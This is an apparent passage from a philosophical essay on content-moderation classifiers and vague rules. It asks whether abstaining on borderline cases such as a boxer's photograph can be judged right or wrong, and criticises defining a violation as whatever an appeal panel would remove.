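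As Schuster notes, labelling by hand also makes "abstain" an answer that can be right or wrong. But abstaining is not obviously the only right answer for a borderline case. *On the Characterization of Borderline Cases* defends the intuition that a speaker is not required to refuse both verdicts at any point in a series running from clear cases to clear non-cases. If so, a reviewer makes no mistake either by calling the boxer's photograph graphic or by declining to say.

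A moderation team may care less about these philosophical reasons than about having to retrain a merged system whenever the cost of a review changes.

### The band as a decision procedure

A platform could reply that it doesn't have to choose among these theories. It has to do something with every post, and the outcomes it wants to avoid, such as a viewer's distress or a successful appeal, happen whether or not a picture is truly graphic. It could define a violation as whatever its final appeal panel would remove. Then p is the probability that the panel would remove the post, which makes sense on every theory of vagueness, so Chow's rule applies again. The platform can check its calibration against the panel's decisions, and a review is worthwhile if the reviewer predicts those decisions well enough to justify its cost.

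This definition makes the panel infallible. Suppose two platforms have the same written rule against graphic violence, but one panel always allows facial injuries and the other always removes them. If each platform's classifier predicts its own panel perfectly, both platforms report no errors and have empty review bands. That may be acceptable for the boxer, because each panel has made a vague rule more precise in its own way. But if one of the panels also removed pomegranate videos, its platform would still report no errors. To tell a mistake from a permissible decision, the platform has to know which cases the written rule already settles, and the procedure was supposed to make that unnecessary.

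The same question arises when a company changes its standard. OpenAI revised its criteria for referring users to the police and said it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account. If the old words "credible and imminent" already covered the account, the original decision not to refer it was an error, but if they left the case open, the company made a choice that it later regretted. A procedure that treats the latest verdict as the correct label counts the original decision as an error in both cases.

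A defender of the procedure can answer that a list of agreed clear cases would be enough. A platform can list beheadings and pomegranates, and test its panel on them, without deciding whether the word "graphic" has a hidden boundary. This is a good answer, but it gives up part of the original claim. The platform still has to judge which cases are clear, independently of its own scores and verdicts, even if it needs no theory of what makes a case borderline.
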